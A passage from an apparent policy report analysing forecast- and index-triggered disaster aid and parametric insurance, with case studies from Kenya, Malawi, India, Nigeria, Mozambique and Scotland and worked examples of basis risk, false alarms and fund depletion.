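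Before the late groups were paid, the early groups scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and relied 6.8% less on coping strategies such as skipping meals. Depression scores were 0.1 standard deviations lower and life satisfaction was 0.18 higher. In Bangladesh, early recipients had also borrowed $9 less. Once the late groups were paid, they caught up on most of these outcomes.

Christian and colleagues regard this as a pure gain, since the early groups were better off during the worst weeks and no worse off later. Humphrey and Kurtz (2026), in *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both*, a review for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, call the total benefit modest at best. The two views are compatible, because eating better during a flood is a real gain even though the trial found no sign that $41 or $115 protected a family's livelihood.

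Larger sums may do more. In a Somali trial cited by Humphrey and Kurtz, households received $210 ahead of a drought, either all at once or in three monthly instalments. Both improved food security, but only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses, perhaps because fodder and vets have to be paid for up front. Humphrey and Kurtz suspect that early cash protects livelihoods mainly when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people know what to do with it. No trial was designed to test whether the severity of the threat matters. But *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help* (Niazi, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a study of drought cash, found that food gains faded and that livestock deaths did not fall significantly.

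These trials help to estimate the value of an early dollar in the threshold formula, but they leave out one advantage of waiting. In Nepal and Bangladesh, WFP chose both groups before the flood. Outside a trial, a programme that pays after a flood can send money to the villages that flooded, while one that pays early has to rely on the forecast. A fair test would include the mistakes each programme makes.

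GiveDirectly's next trial, which would use AI forecasts, may come closer. Rest of World reports that the charity planned it for 2026 in an area of northern Bangladesh with more than 100,000 families. Some would get $85 before a flood, some would get it afterwards, a third group would get only a warning, and a fourth would get nothing. The threshold is a Flood Hub forecast that more than half of a village will flood. No results appear to be public. In *Cash, Crops and Climate*, registered only in August 2026, Baliki et al. (2026) describe a drought trial in Chad that also varies the timing of cash.

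### Payment by smart contract in Kenya

A pilot by Mercy Corps' investment arm went furthest in removing people from the decision to pay. It used a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. Mercy Corps' *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate shocks in the Horn of Africa* explains that the contract would pay herders in Kenya's Kajiado and Laikipia counties if their pasture was poor.

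The index was a measurement and needed no AI. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so satellites can estimate how green the land is with this formula:

vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A smart contract relies on an outside data service, called an oracle, to send it satellite readings because it cannot retrieve them itself. In this pilot, the oracle sent each county's average index for October to December 2023, and the contract calculated what share of the donated money to release.

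Walodja1987 reports in *DIVA Donate completes pilot campaign with Mercy Corps Ventures* that, to the organisers' surprise, the contract released all of Laikipia's money and 16% of Kajiado's, although vegetation in December was at a 12-year high in both counties. Late rains had made the early readings very low and cloud had distorted some of them, and both effects lowered the average.

A single reading distorted by cloud can trigger a payout. Suppose a contract pays when the season's average reading is below 0.40, and the six readings are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.66. The average is 0.41, so the contract doesn't pay. If cloud lowers the third reading to 0.10, the average drops to about 0.38 and the contract pays, even though the pasture ends the season in excellent condition.

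The Kenyan contract allowed three days for anyone to challenge the oracle's reading before it became final. Nobody objected, and the money became available on 5 January 2024. *Securing Smart Contracts With Oracle Dispute Resolution*, a guide from Chainlink, which sells oracle data services, describes this kind of safeguard. A challenge works well against a false number, such as one with a misplaced decimal point. It is little use when the oracle has correctly calculated a badly chosen average, because the contract is then doing what its designers agreed.

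After the three days, the contract pays out on a wrong reading as it would on a correct one. Programmers can add a way to pause or override the contract, but somebody then has to decide when to use it, so the scheme is no longer fully automatic. Once the money is in people's phones, recovering it would mean asking poor families to return it. The opposite error would be worse for the herders. If the oracle reported too high a figure, donors could reclaim the money unless somebody spotted the mistake within three days.

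Even here, people built the payee list and the last step was an ordinary mobile payment. Local volunteers registered 297 herders. Removing duplicates and people without livestock or a wallet on M-Pesa, Kenya's main mobile money service, cut the list to 266. Four payments then failed because the phone numbers had no wallet, so 262 people received an average of $43 each. The money reached them about 14 hours after the contract released it. Walodja1987 gives the usual time as seven to ten days.

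Herders also move with the seasons, according to DIVA Donate's *Case study*, while the index covers a fixed area. A family that enrolled in Laikipia but grazed its animals elsewhere would be paid based on the condition of pasture it wasn't using.

A second round in 2025 covered 517 herders and paid nobody, because the index stayed above the threshold of 0.61. Ripple (2025), the company whose digital currency the scheme used, presents this as proof that the system worked as designed. It is good evidence that the program followed its rule, but it doesn't show whether the herders had enough grass, which somebody would have to check on the ground.

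A newer Kenyan pilot sends the money to a lender instead. Mercy Corps Ventures' *Reducing Climate Vulnerability through Insurance Embedded MSME Loans in Kenya* (2026) describes loans with built-in parametric insurance for market traders. When satellite data show rainfall above a set threshold, a smart contract pays the lender, reducing the trader's debt. The trader can benefit without a working wallet but gets no cash to buy food or replace ruined stock.

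## Disasters that trigger no payment

A family with a working wallet and a place on the payee list still gets nothing if a disaster does not meet the trigger. These missed events can go unrecorded because they produce no payments to examine. Malawi's 2015/16 drought is unusually well documented because an official survey counted the hungry people whom the insurer's model had left out.

### Malawi's drought of 2015/16

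Malawi had bought cover from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that sells parametric insurance to governments through an affiliated company. Its model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate whether a chosen crop received the water it needed. It then uses any shortfall to estimate how many people the drought will affect and what helping them will cost, so the index is a modelled loss. Africa RiskView was a conventional crop-water model, not an AI model.

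Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, sets out the terms. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The policy would pay if the model showed more than 1.39 million people affected and a relief cost above $58.58 million. By Reeves's calculation, it then covered about 27% of the cost above that level, up to a maximum of $30 million:

payout = 0.27 × (modelled relief cost − $58.58 million)

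The rains failed during a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa. Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government and UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would be short of food, a figure they later raised to 6.7 million. Africa RiskView's estimate of the number affected by drought was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing. Those people were all in two central districts, although the survey found the worst hunger in the south.

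Malawi had planned for any payout to arrive in May, so that food distribution could start by August. Instead, the government spent those months disputing the result. African Risk Capacity first compared its satellite rainfall data with Malawi's ground measurements and found that the two agreed. It then commissioned researchers at a university in Lilongwe to survey farming households.

The survey found that the model's main error was assuming that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched to varieties that take 90 days. Reeves puts these faster varieties at 60% of the maize planted. They were riskier in a year like 2016, because a short-season crop has less time to recover when rain returns after a dry spell. The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout* quotes a Malawian official as saying that changing only the crop raised the estimate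 from 20,000 people to two million.

African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 14 November, under an amended policy, but still had to approve Malawi's plan for spending it. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency declaration. By the formula above, $8.1 million corresponds to a modelled relief cost of about $88.6 million. The government and the UN had estimated the cost at $395 million, so the payout covered 2% of that estimate.

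### What ActionAid and the insurer dispute

African Risk Capacity calls ActionAid's criticism misguided and a generalisation from one season in one country. The insurer says Africa RiskView worked as designed and produced the right result once it had accurate data. It denies that it negotiated the payout and says its members, including other African governments, unanimously approved the change to the policy. It expected the money to help 810,000 people.

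A senior Malawian official gave Reeves a different account, saying that the agency's staff had refused to review the result, so the government had to take its case to the board. In September 2016, a minister told a Malawian newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, half the eventual sum. That looks like bargaining, although the final figure may still have come from the formula. African Risk Capacity confirmed to Reeves that it had no set process for reviewing a decision not to pay.

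The insurer says the index triggered the payout, but this is true only under the amended policy. Under the policy Malawi signed before the season, the payout was zero. The insurer deserves credit for correcting the mistake, but buyers cannot count on corrections that depend on an insurer's goodwill. Germany, one of the company's funders, said publicly that Malawi's case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts.

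African Risk Capacity also said that the corrected model matched the drought's real effect on food security, but the model's figure of two million people was less than a third of the survey's 6.7 million. Part of the gap arose because the survey counted everyone who would be short of food, whereas the model was designed to estimate only the effect of that season's low rainfall. It left out people still recovering from the floods and drought of 2015, and those who could no longer afford maize, which in May cost over 60% more than usual for the time of year. The policy would not have covered these people even if the model had worked perfectly.

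Reeves also obtained an internal presentation in which the insurer listed other weaknesses in the model. It did not use the season's actual temperatures, although heat dries out crops. It assumed that farmers planted as soon as 20 mm of rain fell within ten days, even if a dry spell followed. The insurer called the outcome a "perfect storm" in which all the inaccuracies skewed the result in the same direction.

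One of these weaknesses makes the policy less useful after a run of bad years, because the model compared each season with the median of the previous five. If a district's maize received 70%, 74%, 76%, 92% and 95% of the water it needed in those seasons, the median would be 76%, and a season at 72% would look only 5% worse than normal. If the five seasons before those were all at 92%, a ten-year median would be 92%, and the same season would look 22% worse.

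### Which faults an AI model would share

An AI model could easily make the same mistake about the maize. African Risk Capacity's early analysis suggested that the designers made it by fitting their model to past droughts instead of current farming. A network trained on past harvests of slow-maturing maize would also give poor estimates once farmers changed varieties.

AI would not fix the gaps in what the policy covered either. If designers leave out food prices and last year's losses, a better estimate of this year's harvest still misses the people those factors affect. Designers also chose the five-year median, which they could use with any model.

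A learned model could avoid some of these faults more easily, because it can use temperature, and satellite images could help it estimate when fields turned green instead of assuming a planting date. But its mistakes might take longer to trace. In Africa RiskView, staff could change the length of the growing season and run the model again. A neural network may have no such setting, so its developers would have to retrain it on data about the new crop. In Malawi, nobody had collected those data until after the drought.

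### Malawi's later payouts

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17 but later returned to the scheme. By 2022 it had four policies for different regions, and after the driest season since 1981 they paid out at least $14.2 million, according to Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC*. Officials had wanted regional cover in 2015 because an older drought contract, based on a national average, had never paid. Good rain in one region had always offset drought in another.

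After another El Niño drought, Malawi received $11.2 million in August 2024. ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million* reports that the money would support more than 350,000 households, while ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* reports food assistance for around 235,000. That is about $32 or $48 per household, depending on the count.

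The next payout was much smaller. *Malawi Receives US$3.3 Million Insurance Payout from ARC to Address Drought Impacts* (Southern African Times, 2025) reports $3.07 million from an ordinary drought policy and $311,037 from an "anticipatory" one. Donors paid both premiums. Africa RiskView had estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million Malawians that season, so the total came to about 38 cents per person.

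The anticipatory policy appears to respond to a rain shortage that has already begun, not to a forecast, although it can pay before the harvest. *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, an EU case study from the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme, describes a policy that pays when too little rain falls early in the season, and says work on adding seasonal forecasts is still under way. The newspaper, however, says climate forecasts trigger the policy.

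Disagreements between the drought model and conditions on the ground have continued to delay payouts elsewhere. Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, examined 16 drought payouts to African countries between 2020 and 2023. The median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days without the countries that had such disagreements. They recommended a standard, faster process for these cases and an outside review of the model. Of the five responses they studied closely, only one was faster than traditional aid.

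Traditional aid is also a weaker fallback than it was in 2016. allAfrica's *As 2.6 Million Hungry Malawians Fight Drought and Aid Cuts* reports that 2.6 million people in Malawi face acute food shortages until March 2027, but WFP can afford to reach only 400,000. Forecasters expect another El Niño, and Malawi24's *Malawi faces K324.8 billion El Niño funding gap* (2026) reports that the national plan to prepare for it has only a third of the money it needs. OCHA said Malawi was ready for anticipatory action but had not activated it, and warned that money released after October might come too late to prevent widespread crop failure.

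### Why a missed event is worse under insurance

If a free aid scheme misses a disaster, people are no worse off than they would have been without it. If an insurance scheme misses one, policyholders have also lost the premium. Suppose a farmer has wealth of 100 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Insurance costs 12 and should pay 50 after a loss, but the index fails to trigger a payout for 30% of losses and never triggers one when there is no loss.

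| Outcome | Chance | Wealth without insurance | Wealth with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 80% | 100 | 88 |
| Loss, with a payout | 14% | 50 | 88 |
| Loss, no payout | 6% | 50 | 38 |

Insurance reduces the chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 6%, but lowers the farmer's wealth in the worst case from 50 to 38. The policy pays out an average of 7 a year and costs 12, so the farmer's average wealth also falls, from 90 to 85.

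Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, worked out how the risk of a disaster triggering no payment affects demand. Buyers who care only about their average wealth should refuse the policy because it costs more than it pays out on average. Those who care only about the worst case should refuse it too. Only people between these extremes might want it, whereas with ordinary insurance the most cautious people gain the most from full cover.

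Even many moderately risk-averse people should refuse the example policy. Take a farmer for whom halving wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. Without insurance, the gamble is worth the same to this farmer as a certain 87.1. A policy that cost 12 and paid after every loss would leave a certain 88, so it would be worth buying. If 30% of losses go unpaid, being insured is worth only 83.7, so missed events alone make the policy a bad purchase.

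Clarke also found a test that shows when nobody who dislikes risk should buy any cover. Let p be the chance of a loss, q the chance of a payout, r the chance of a loss without a payout, and m the premium divided by the average payout. Cover is a bad buy for everyone if

(p − r) / p ≤ q × m

The left side is the share of losses that lead to a payout, and the right side is the premium as a share of the sum insured. When the inequality holds, the average payout in a loss year is no greater than the premium, so insurance leaves buyers no better off on average in the years when they need help. In the example, the left side is 70% and the right side is 24%, so the inequality does not hold and the policy passes the test. A small amount of cover could therefore suit some farmers even though full cover would not.

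A policy can pass the test and still be worth buying only in small amounts. Clarke calculates that a cautious buyer should insure at most 4.5% of the possible loss if losses and payouts each occur in one year out of five, a third of losses go unpaid, and the premium is three times the average payout. Clarke assumes that people worry less about a given risk as they become richer.

Clarke then applied the theory to maize yields and weather insurance in 31 districts of a developing country. There, nobody who disliked risk should have bought cover that cost more than 1.75 times the average payout. All the unsubsidised Indian weather policies for which he had figures cost at least that much. Many farmers may therefore have recognised a bad product, though researchers had often blamed low sales on farmers' poor understanding or lack of cash. The 1.75 limit depends on how well the index matched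 yields in those districts, and Clarke had at most nine years of records for each.

A donor can remove the extra loss by paying the premium, which returns the farmer's worst case to 50. Giving the farmer the 12 in cash instead would raise the worst case to 62. Paying the premium therefore makes sense only if a larger sum after most losses is worth more than a smaller sum that arrives every time.

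Regulators could also keep the worst policies off the market. *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* (2017) recommends public standards that set a maximum level of basis risk. CIAT's *Advances in Modeling and Sensors Can Help Farmers and Insurers Manage Risk* describes a minimum standard under which insurance must not leave farmers worse off. To apply either standard, a regulator needs records of both payouts and losses. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016) address this measurement problem for the World Bank in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*.

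### Near misses in Ahmedabad's heat

A household insurance scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat pays when measured temperatures reach a threshold. It began in 2024 with 26,000 women. The insurer, Go Digit, runs it with a non-profit, Mahila Housing Trust. According to AFP's *In India, heat-triggered insurance offers 'some relief'*, the trigger for Lata Solanki, who sells clothes door to door in Ahmedabad, was two consecutive days at 43.72°C. Temperatures a fraction of a degree lower would not have triggered a payment. AFP does not mention AI.

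If three days reach 44.5°C, 43.6°C and 44.8°C, nobody is paid, because the payment requires two consecutive days of at least 43.72°C and the middle day is 0.12°C too cool. Two consecutive days at exactly 43.72°C would trigger the full payment for that level, even though the first spell lasted longer and had two hotter days. If an insurer used an uncorrected AI forecast instead of thermometer readings, any tendency to underpredict record heat would cause more missed payments.

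Solanki worked through a heatwave in 2023, before she joined the scheme, then was ill at home for 20 days and lost at least Rs 2,000 in income. The following year the scheme paid her Rs 750, which was more than the Rs 354 premium but much less than she would lose to a similar illness. In 2025 the temperature did not reach the threshold, so it paid nobody. AFP gives no figures for what the women lost that summer, so it is unclear whether the scheme should have paid.

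For 2026, the scheme lowered the threshold to 42.74°C and set payments of Rs 850 to Rs 2,000, depending on the temperature. The lower threshold should reduce misses, but a woman's payment still jumps from nothing to Rs 850 at that temperature. Designers could make the jump smaller by starting with small payments at a lower temperature. They would then have to fund more payouts, and transfer costs can use up much of a very small payment.

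Payouts also arrive late because the scheme calculates them in September, at the end of the hot season. A woman who stays at home during a heatwave in May has to get by for four months before any money comes. A charity, Climate Resilience for All, paid the original premiums, but Solanki told AFP that she would stay in the scheme even if she had to pay the premium herself. If she paid the original Rs 354 and again lost Rs 2,000 without a payout, she would be Rs 2,354 worse off.

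Some Indian insurers now combine heat and rain in one policy. In *India's extreme heat spell giving parametric insurance a longer season* (Varier, 2026), a Go Digit actuary says that sudden rain may still lead to a payout if the heat trigger is not met. This raises the chance of a payout in any given year but does not necessarily help with losses from heat. A seller who falls ill from the heat in May might be paid only because a storm happens to hit in July.

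Varier also reports that insurers expect more claims but plan to revise the terms that trigger payouts rather than raise premiums sharply. Customers have reason to watch those terms closely, because a higher threshold can reduce a policy's value as much as a higher premium and is harder to notice.

### Floods outside the covered area

Many people receive no payment because no trigger covers where they live. Nigeria's 2025 flood scheme, triggered by river flow at Wuroboki, paid in four local government areas of Adamawa State. Floods affected 112 local government areas, according to allAfrica's *WFP Scales Up Anticipatory Action in Northeast Nigeria As Flood Threat Looms* (2025). Even a perfect forecast at Wuroboki would not have released payments in the other 108.

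A hit rate does not reflect this gap, because it counts only floods in places the scheme covers. If all four areas flooded after the payment, the hit rate could be 100% even though the scheme reached fewer than 4% of the affected areas.

Lack of money was a large part of the problem. WFP gave about 8,800 households $139 each. Paying the same number of households per area in the other 108 areas would have cost about $33 million, excluding staff, lists and new triggers. WFP's share of the CERF money for the scheme was $1.75 million. WFP also warned that it had no contingency funds or food stocks if the floods got worse.

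Extending cover before the season would require building triggers for other rivers and paying for more floods. If the budget stayed the same, payments would have to be smaller or the threshold higher. Designers may reasonably prefer to protect four areas properly, but they should publish the boundaries so that people outside them know not to expect a payment.

### Keeping a reserve for missed events

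A reserve fund can pay people whom the index missed. In the insurance example, paying 50 after every missed loss would cost an average of 3 a year per policyholder (6% of 50) and raise the premium from 12 to 15, not counting the cost of checking losses.

Contributions based on the yearly average can leave the reserve short in a single bad year, because an index that misses a drought usually misses it for everyone in the area. If all 10,000 policyholders lost 50 in the same missed drought, the reserve would have to pay 500,000. Saving that much from contributions of 30,000 a year would take almost 17 years. A new fund therefore needs a large initial sum, a loan or its own insurance.

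Reeves criticises African Risk Capacity for having no such fund. The commercial objection is that parametric insurance works because buyers cannot influence the payout. If farmers know a reserve will cover any loss, they may take more risks with their crops. Reeves replies that this concern should not decide the design of a scheme meant to help poor people, and that many development projects encourage farmers to take more risks. That answer is reasonable for small payments after a severe drought, but a fund that covered every loss would be much easier to abuse.

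African Risk Capacity's insurance company now runs a reserve called REPAIR for the World Bank, which pays governments after they request money. Club of Mozambique's *Rapid flood response funding Malawi and Mozambique secure over USD 22.3 million* reports that Malawi received $2.375 million within seven business days of its request, after floods that began in late December 2025. The floods had directly affected over 49,000 people, so the payment came to about $48 per person. At that rate, helping the 6.7 million people short of food in 2016 would have cost about $325 million.

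A reserve can also work alongside insurance. After two cyclones hit Madagascar in early 2026, the government first drew $19.9 million from REPAIR, and its parametric policy then paid about $5.6 million, according to News Ghana's *Africa's Climate Finance Model Pays Out as Madagascar Cyclones Hit Hard*. Most of the government's money would have been available even if the storms had narrowly missed the insurance threshold. But someone has to judge each request to the reserve, and one large disaster can empty it before the next.

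Clarke and another economist, Hill, later studied African Risk Capacity's costs. Reeves reports their finding that, if each $1 of payout costs $1.50 to provide, insurance that pays more often than about once in six years is worse value than giving the premium to governments. Malawi's policy was supposed to pay once in five years, which suggests that a reserve would have suited the country better. African Risk Capacity replies that governments with urgent needs struggle to leave savings untouched, and that pooling countries' risks roughly halves the cost of insurance because a drought is unlikely to hit the whole continent at once.

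### Adding a second trigger based on damage

Another remedy is to pay when either the index or a survey of actual damage reaches its threshold. In Malawi, the survey in May 2016 found 6.5 million people short of food, above the policy's threshold of 1.39 million. The payout formula gives about $91 million when applied to the government's $395 million estimate, so Malawi would have received the maximum of $30 million. It could also have received the money months earlier, since nobody would have had to establish what kind of maize farmers had planted.

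But the same threshold would not work for a survey that counts hunger from all causes. Surveys also found 2.8 million people short of food after the 2015 harvest and 2.6 million in 2026. A policy that paid at 1.39 million people would have paid in all three years, and its premium would have been close to the payout. The designers would need a higher threshold or a way to separate drought from other causes of hunger, which would bring back some of the modelling that the survey was supposed to avoid.

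A survey also takes time and costs money. As with crop cutting in Madhya Pradesh, either the claimant or the insurer may try to influence the results. The survey needs staff whom neither side controls. It needs a deadline too, or it could take as long as the argument in Malawi.

A second trigger will also miss some losses. Suppose it detects two-thirds of the losses that the index missed in the insurance example. The chance of a loss without a payout then falls from 6% to 2%. The extra payouts cost an average of 2 a year, so the premium rises to at least 14. For the 2% who still receive nothing after a loss, the worst case falls from 38 to 36.

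Refunding the premium after an unpaid loss is a cheaper way to protect the farmer in the worst case. It would bring the farmer's wealth back to 50 at an average cost of 0.72 a year, or nearly 0.8 if the refund also covers what it adds to the premium. Clarke shows that even this small refund would make full cover attractive to the most cautious buyers, because insurance could no longer add to their loss.

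Someone still has to confirm the loss. Clarke doubts that an insurance company could do this cheaply for small farms and suggests leaving it to local groups whose members know each other's fields. *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* similarly proposes that a local institution buy the cover and share any payout among its members. This helps when the index triggers a payment but losses vary from farm to farm, although influential members may claim more than they lost. If the index misses losses across the whole area, the group has no payout to share.

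### Dropping the weather condition

In Scotland, a cold spell can no longer fail to trigger a payment, because the government pays every eligible person each winter, whatever the weather. The Winter Heating Payment, which replaced the Cold Weather Payment from February 2023, does not depend on cold weather in a specific area, according to Social Security Scotland's *Low Income Winter Heating Assistance changes name to Winter Heating Payment*. A public consultation on dropping that condition ended in February 2022, according to the Scottish Government's *Winter Heating Payment Low Income Scotland Fairer Scotland Duty Assessment*.

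GB News' *Cold Weather Payment Scheme replaced in Scotland* reports that eligibility stayed the same when the Winter Heating Payment replaced the Cold Weather Payment, and that the first payment was £50. It has since risen to £62, according to One Parent Families Scotland's *Winter Heating Payment* (2026). The new payment doesn't depend on measured or forecast temperatures, so a village that is colder than its weather station no longer loses out.

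The new scheme costs much more than the old one in a mild winter. The old scheme paid people in Scotland £325,000 in 2021-22, according to the price-comparison site SimplySwitch. Social Security Scotland's *Winter Heating Benefits* (2025) records 465,510 payments under the new scheme in 2024-25, worth £27.3 million, or 84 times as much. The average payment was about £59. At £25 for each cold week, the old scheme would have cost the same only if recipients had averaged 2.3 cold weeks.

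The cost of Scotland's winter heating payment is much easier to predict. Scottish Government's *Over 837,000 winter heating payments made* (2025) expected 475,000 people to receive £59.75 each in 2025-26, a total of £28.4 million regardless of the temperature. Most people were due to receive the money by the end of December, so they could spend it before the coldest weeks instead of waiting for a weather station to record temperatures low enough to trigger a payment.

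Scotland's fixed payment removes the risk of receiving nothing in a cold winter, but it does not rise with the need for heating, so people in the coldest places can lose out. They now receive £62, the same as people in mild towns. Under the old rules, they would receive £75 for three cold weeks and £150 for six.

This approach suits a fairly small cost that recurs every winter. It would help little in a severe drought, when people need a large sum at once. If Malawi had divided its $4.7 million premium equally among the 6.7 million people who were short of food in 2016, each would have received about 70 cents.

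## Payments for disasters that do not arrive

A trigger can also release money for a disaster that never reaches the people paid. This happened in Mozambique in March 2023, when GiveDirectly tried to pay people before a flood. As Cyclone Freddy approached its second landfall, a Google Research model predicted dangerous river levels. That forecast triggered the payments, and the charity sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $941,000 in total.

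Severe floods missed those villages but hit some nearby where the charity had enrolled nobody. Google could check the model against only one dataset, 50 years of government river measurements. GiveDirectly does not say whether the model used AI, although Google's current flood service uses it.

How bad the forecast looks depends on the area used to score it. Across the whole region, the activation might count as a hit, because Freddy was a major storm and caused floods. Scored village by village, it produced 11 false alarms, and the flooded neighbours received nothing.

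### Why the money could not follow the storm

As Cyclone Freddy approached, GiveDirectly could tell that it would probably hit hardest far north of the enrolled villages. Staff could not redirect the payments there because they had no list of recipients in that area. They had enrolled people in person, at events where residents could get a SIM card and a mobile money account, and the budget covered only a small area.

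The charity saw two ways to cover a larger area. It could use phone data or disaster registers to find people in a storm's path and enrol them remotely. This would probably exclude the poorest half of affected families, who have no SIM card. Or it could enrol more villages in person before the season, which would leave less money for the payments.

Suppose a charity has $960,000, enrolment costs $15 per person and each payment is $225. It can enrol 4,000 people and pay them all. If it enrols 20,000, it can afford only 2,933 payments but can choose the villages in most danger. If the chance of paying the right villages rises from 40% to 80%, the average number of flooded people paid rises from 1,600 to about 2,350. The wider list is worth its cost if that chance rises to at least 55%.

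After its programme in Mozambique, GiveDirectly planned to enrol larger areas, combine several predictors and learn from residents' experience of past floods. It also aimed to pay four to five days before a major flood, because residents had said they needed more time to use the money. Its 2024 programme in Kogi adopted some of these changes, including phone enrolment and checks against local reports.

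### The "no regrets" argument

GiveDirectly defends paying on an uncertain forecast with the "no regrets" principle that money helps very poor people whether or not the flood comes. Of the people it paid in Mozambique, 90% had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. The charity says nearly all the families used the money to become more resilient.

This is a strong reason to give these families money but a weaker reason to use a forecast trigger, because a charity that only wanted to reach poor people could have paid them without one. The loss from a false alarm depends on how else the money could have been used.

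In the threshold example, the invented value of a dollar was $1.00 if paid when no flood followed, $1.20 if kept and $1.80 if paid before a flood. At those values, the Mozambique payments would have lost about $188,000 of value compared with keeping the money, and about $753,000 compared with paying the neighbours who flooded. Paying the neighbours was no longer possible by the time Freddy approached, so most of the larger loss would have come from the earlier choice of where to enrol people.

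Recipients may also lose money by acting on a false alarm. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) list early harvesting as one of the protective actions that advance notice makes possible. If a farmer cuts a crop early, gets $180 for it instead of $300, and the flood never comes, the farmer has lost $120. A payment of $225 would cover this loss, but the $41 that WFP paid in Bangladesh would not.

Readers of the charity's account on an online forum raised another possible drawback, that the payments might encourage people to stay in places that flood. Most of those who replied thought the risk was small, because few people receive the money and those who do cannot count on getting it again. One reader said they would worry more if the same people were paid every season.

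### When a false alarm empties the fund

The "no regrets" argument is weakest when a fund can pay only once a season. Suppose a fund holds $1 million, enough for one activation. A forecast in June turns out to be a false alarm, and a real flood follows in August. With the same values, the season could go three ways.

| What the fund does | Value in June | Value in August | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
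| Pays in June and has nothing left | $1.0 million | $0 | $1.0 million |
| Waits and pays in August | $0 | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Pays in June, then donors refill it | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.6 million, after subtracting the $1.2 million that the refill was worth elsewhere |

The false alarm costs $200,000 of value if donors refill the fund in time and $800,000 if they do not. Paying out half the fund each time would produce $1.4 million of value this season, but each family would receive half as much.

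The fund does not know in June what will happen in August, so it has to allow for the chance of needing the money later. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a second alarm, and a flood follows three-quarters of such alarms. A dollar paid on the second alarm is then worth 0.75 × $1.80 + 0.25 × $1.00, or $1.60. A dollar kept in June is worth the average of $1.60 and $1.20, or $1.40. The cut-off for paying in June becomes

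(1.4 − 1.0) / (1.8 − 1.0) = 50%

The cut-off for a fund that has to make its money last is 50%, twice the 25% cut-off for a fund that reliable donors can refill. A June forecast with a 40% chance of flooding would therefore justify a payment from the fund that can refill, but not from the other.

### How aid funds recover after paying

IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) examines small plans that national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies can activate with up to about 220,000 Swiss francs per plan from the federation's emergency fund. By June 2025, societies had activated five. The forecast cold wave in Kazakhstan, heatwave in Greece and floods in Nigeria occurred, but the floods forecast in Djibouti and Nepal did not. The review does not attribute any of these forecasts to AI.

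Two false alarms in five is a false alarm ratio of 40%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. If the long-run ratio were 40% and every activation cost the full 220,000 francs, the fund would spend about 367,000 francs for each real hazard. IFRC lists false activations as a risk to the fund's finances and to the trust of communities and partners.

IFRC also recommends clearer guidance on which triggers are "good enough" and on whether a society may activate a plan when its formal trigger has not been met. More flexibility could prevent missed events, particularly where data are poor, but could also cause more false alarms.

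In Djibouti, the national society began responding to a forecast flood before the fund's money arrived, and the flood never came. The forecast reached the threshold on 14 November 2023, and staff worked from 16 to 23 November with the society's own money. The fund's transfer came seven days after the official notification, when the work was almost over.

After a plan activates, refilling the fund requires more donations, and the plan may need new approval before it can pay again. No society had completed this reapproval by the time of the review. First approvals took an average of 205 days from submission. If renewal took as long, a plan used on 1 June would not be ready until late December, after many flood seasons have ended. IFRC recommends a light, quick renewal process that restores cover before the next season.

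Missing approval can block a payment even when the forecast is right. In late August 2025, rivers in Pakistan met two triggers while a new national plan was awaiting final approval, so the emergency fund could not pay. The German Red Cross and the German government paid instead. GiveDirectly had no standing fund after Mozambique and appealed to donors, who it said usually release money only after a flood.

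### When a forecast cold spell does not occur in Britain

The Cold Weather Payment does not have this depletion problem, because DWP pays for every qualifying week, whatever the total cost that winter. A false alarm in December does not reduce what a household can receive in January.

Households also keep the payment if the cold never comes, because a forecast alone is enough under the 1988 regulations. In the earlier Heathrow example, each eligible household would keep its £25 despite the mild week. If 100,000 eligible households were linked to the station, the false alarm would cost £2.5 million.

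The rule against paying twice for overlapping periods limits the cost when a forecast is slightly wrong about when a cold spell will happen. A bigger timing error can double the cost. If the Met Office forecasts cold for days 1 to 7 but the cold week runs from day 8 to day 14, the two periods do not overlap, so DWP pays for both and the household receives £50 for one cold week.

### Drought insurance that pays early

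Insurance buyers, or the donors who support them, pay for expected false alarms through the premium. African Risk Capacity's anticipatory drought policy for Malawi and Zambia is an example. Its index comes from Africa RiskView, the conventional crop model that gave the wrong result for Malawi's drought in 2016. In *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, Poole, Anand and colleagues (2024) use "AI" to mean "anticipatory insurance", not artificial intelligence.

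The policy relies on measured rainfall but pays before the harvest, so the loss is still a prediction. A dry start followed by good rain can cause a false alarm, much as late rain did in Laikipia.

Poole and colleagues calculated when such a policy would be worth buying. The policy had not yet paid out, so they had no real false alarm rate to use. They assumed instead that the correlation between droughts and payouts was between 0.2 and 0.8. If droughts and payouts each happen in one year out of five, we can convert this into a false alarm ratio:

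false alarm ratio = (1 − 0.2) × (1 − correlation)

At a correlation of 0.8, 16% of payouts are false alarms, and at 0.2, 64% are. In each case, the same share of droughts would go unpaid. A trigger in this range could therefore be good or very poor.

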